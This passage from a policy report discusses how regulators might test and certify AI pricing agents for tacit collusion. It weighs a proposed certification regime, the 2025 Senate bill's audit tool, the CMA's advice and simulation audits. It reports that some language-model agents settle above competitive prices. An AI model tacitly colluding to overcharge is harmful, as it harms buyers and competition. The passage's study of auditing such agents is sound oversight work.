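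The presumption of intent also goes further than the evidence. Riemer and colleagues base it mostly on a small DeepSeek model, while o3-mini settled at the Nash price in another study. But a testing requirement can be justified without the presumption, because models differ and a change of wording can matter so much that neither a firm nor a regulator can predict which agents will overcharge.

Critics also call certification premature and burdensome while models are changing so quickly, and would rather monitor agents in use and act on violations. Riemer and colleagues reply that tacit collusion leaves no violation to observe, but this does not address the cost of certification. The simulations are cheap to run, at least with an inexpensive model. Garra's whole set of experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1 cost roughly $100 in fees to the model's host. The larger costs would come from building realistic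 test markets, keeping them secret and repeating the test after every change of model or prompt. A large retailer could afford this more easily than a small shop, so a badly designed requirement might itself reduce competition. Software suppliers could spread the cost by obtaining approval for a standard agent that many small sellers use.

In slides for the paper, Riemer and colleagues concede that an adequate certification will be difficult to design.

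### What authorities and legislators propose

The *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, lists "creating an antitrust law enforcement audit tool" among its purposes. According to PolicyRisk, the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission could require a firm to deliver a certified report on its pricing algorithm, typically within 30 days. The report would describe the algorithm's rules, training data and developers, and whether it acts autonomously, but the audit tool would not include a test of prices.

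The bill would also prohibit pricing algorithms trained on competitors' nonpublic data, with civil penalties of at least $10,000 a day. Neither measure would establish whether an agent that reads only posted prices is overcharging. PolicySoup's tracking page for the bill, *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*, says the bill would also create a presumption of agreement in cases of algorithmic price fixing. Senators introduced the bill in January 2025, and the page lists it as still in committee.

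In 2026, Britain's CMA suggested that firms stress-test their prompts, which leaves the testing to the firms. A market investigation may be more useful here, since its remedies might include a duty to keep price records or submit an agent for testing.

San Francisco has banned algorithmic rent-setting. Hartline and colleagues criticise the ban because it also excludes algorithms that would make the market more competitive. They would allow any algorithm that passes their audit and make failing it illegal without further proof of harm. Failing is not an offence under current US law, so legislators would have to make it one and decide how much regret to allow.

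Agencies could use simulation before any such law exists. An investigator who obtained a firm's agent could run it in a model of the firm's market, replace its rival with a program that undercuts it, and see whether the agent competes. The investigator could also enter the costs the firm claims and check whether they explain its prices. The results could help an agency decide which markets to investigate, but they would not prove an agreement.

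To run such a simulation, the agency would need the exact version of the model, the full prompt, the agent's notes and the data it received. A provider may withdraw a model before an investigation ends, so firms or providers would also have to keep old versions available. The report in the Senate bill, as PolicyRisk summarises it, covers rules and training data, but it would also have to include the model version, prompt, notes and input data to allow a simulation.
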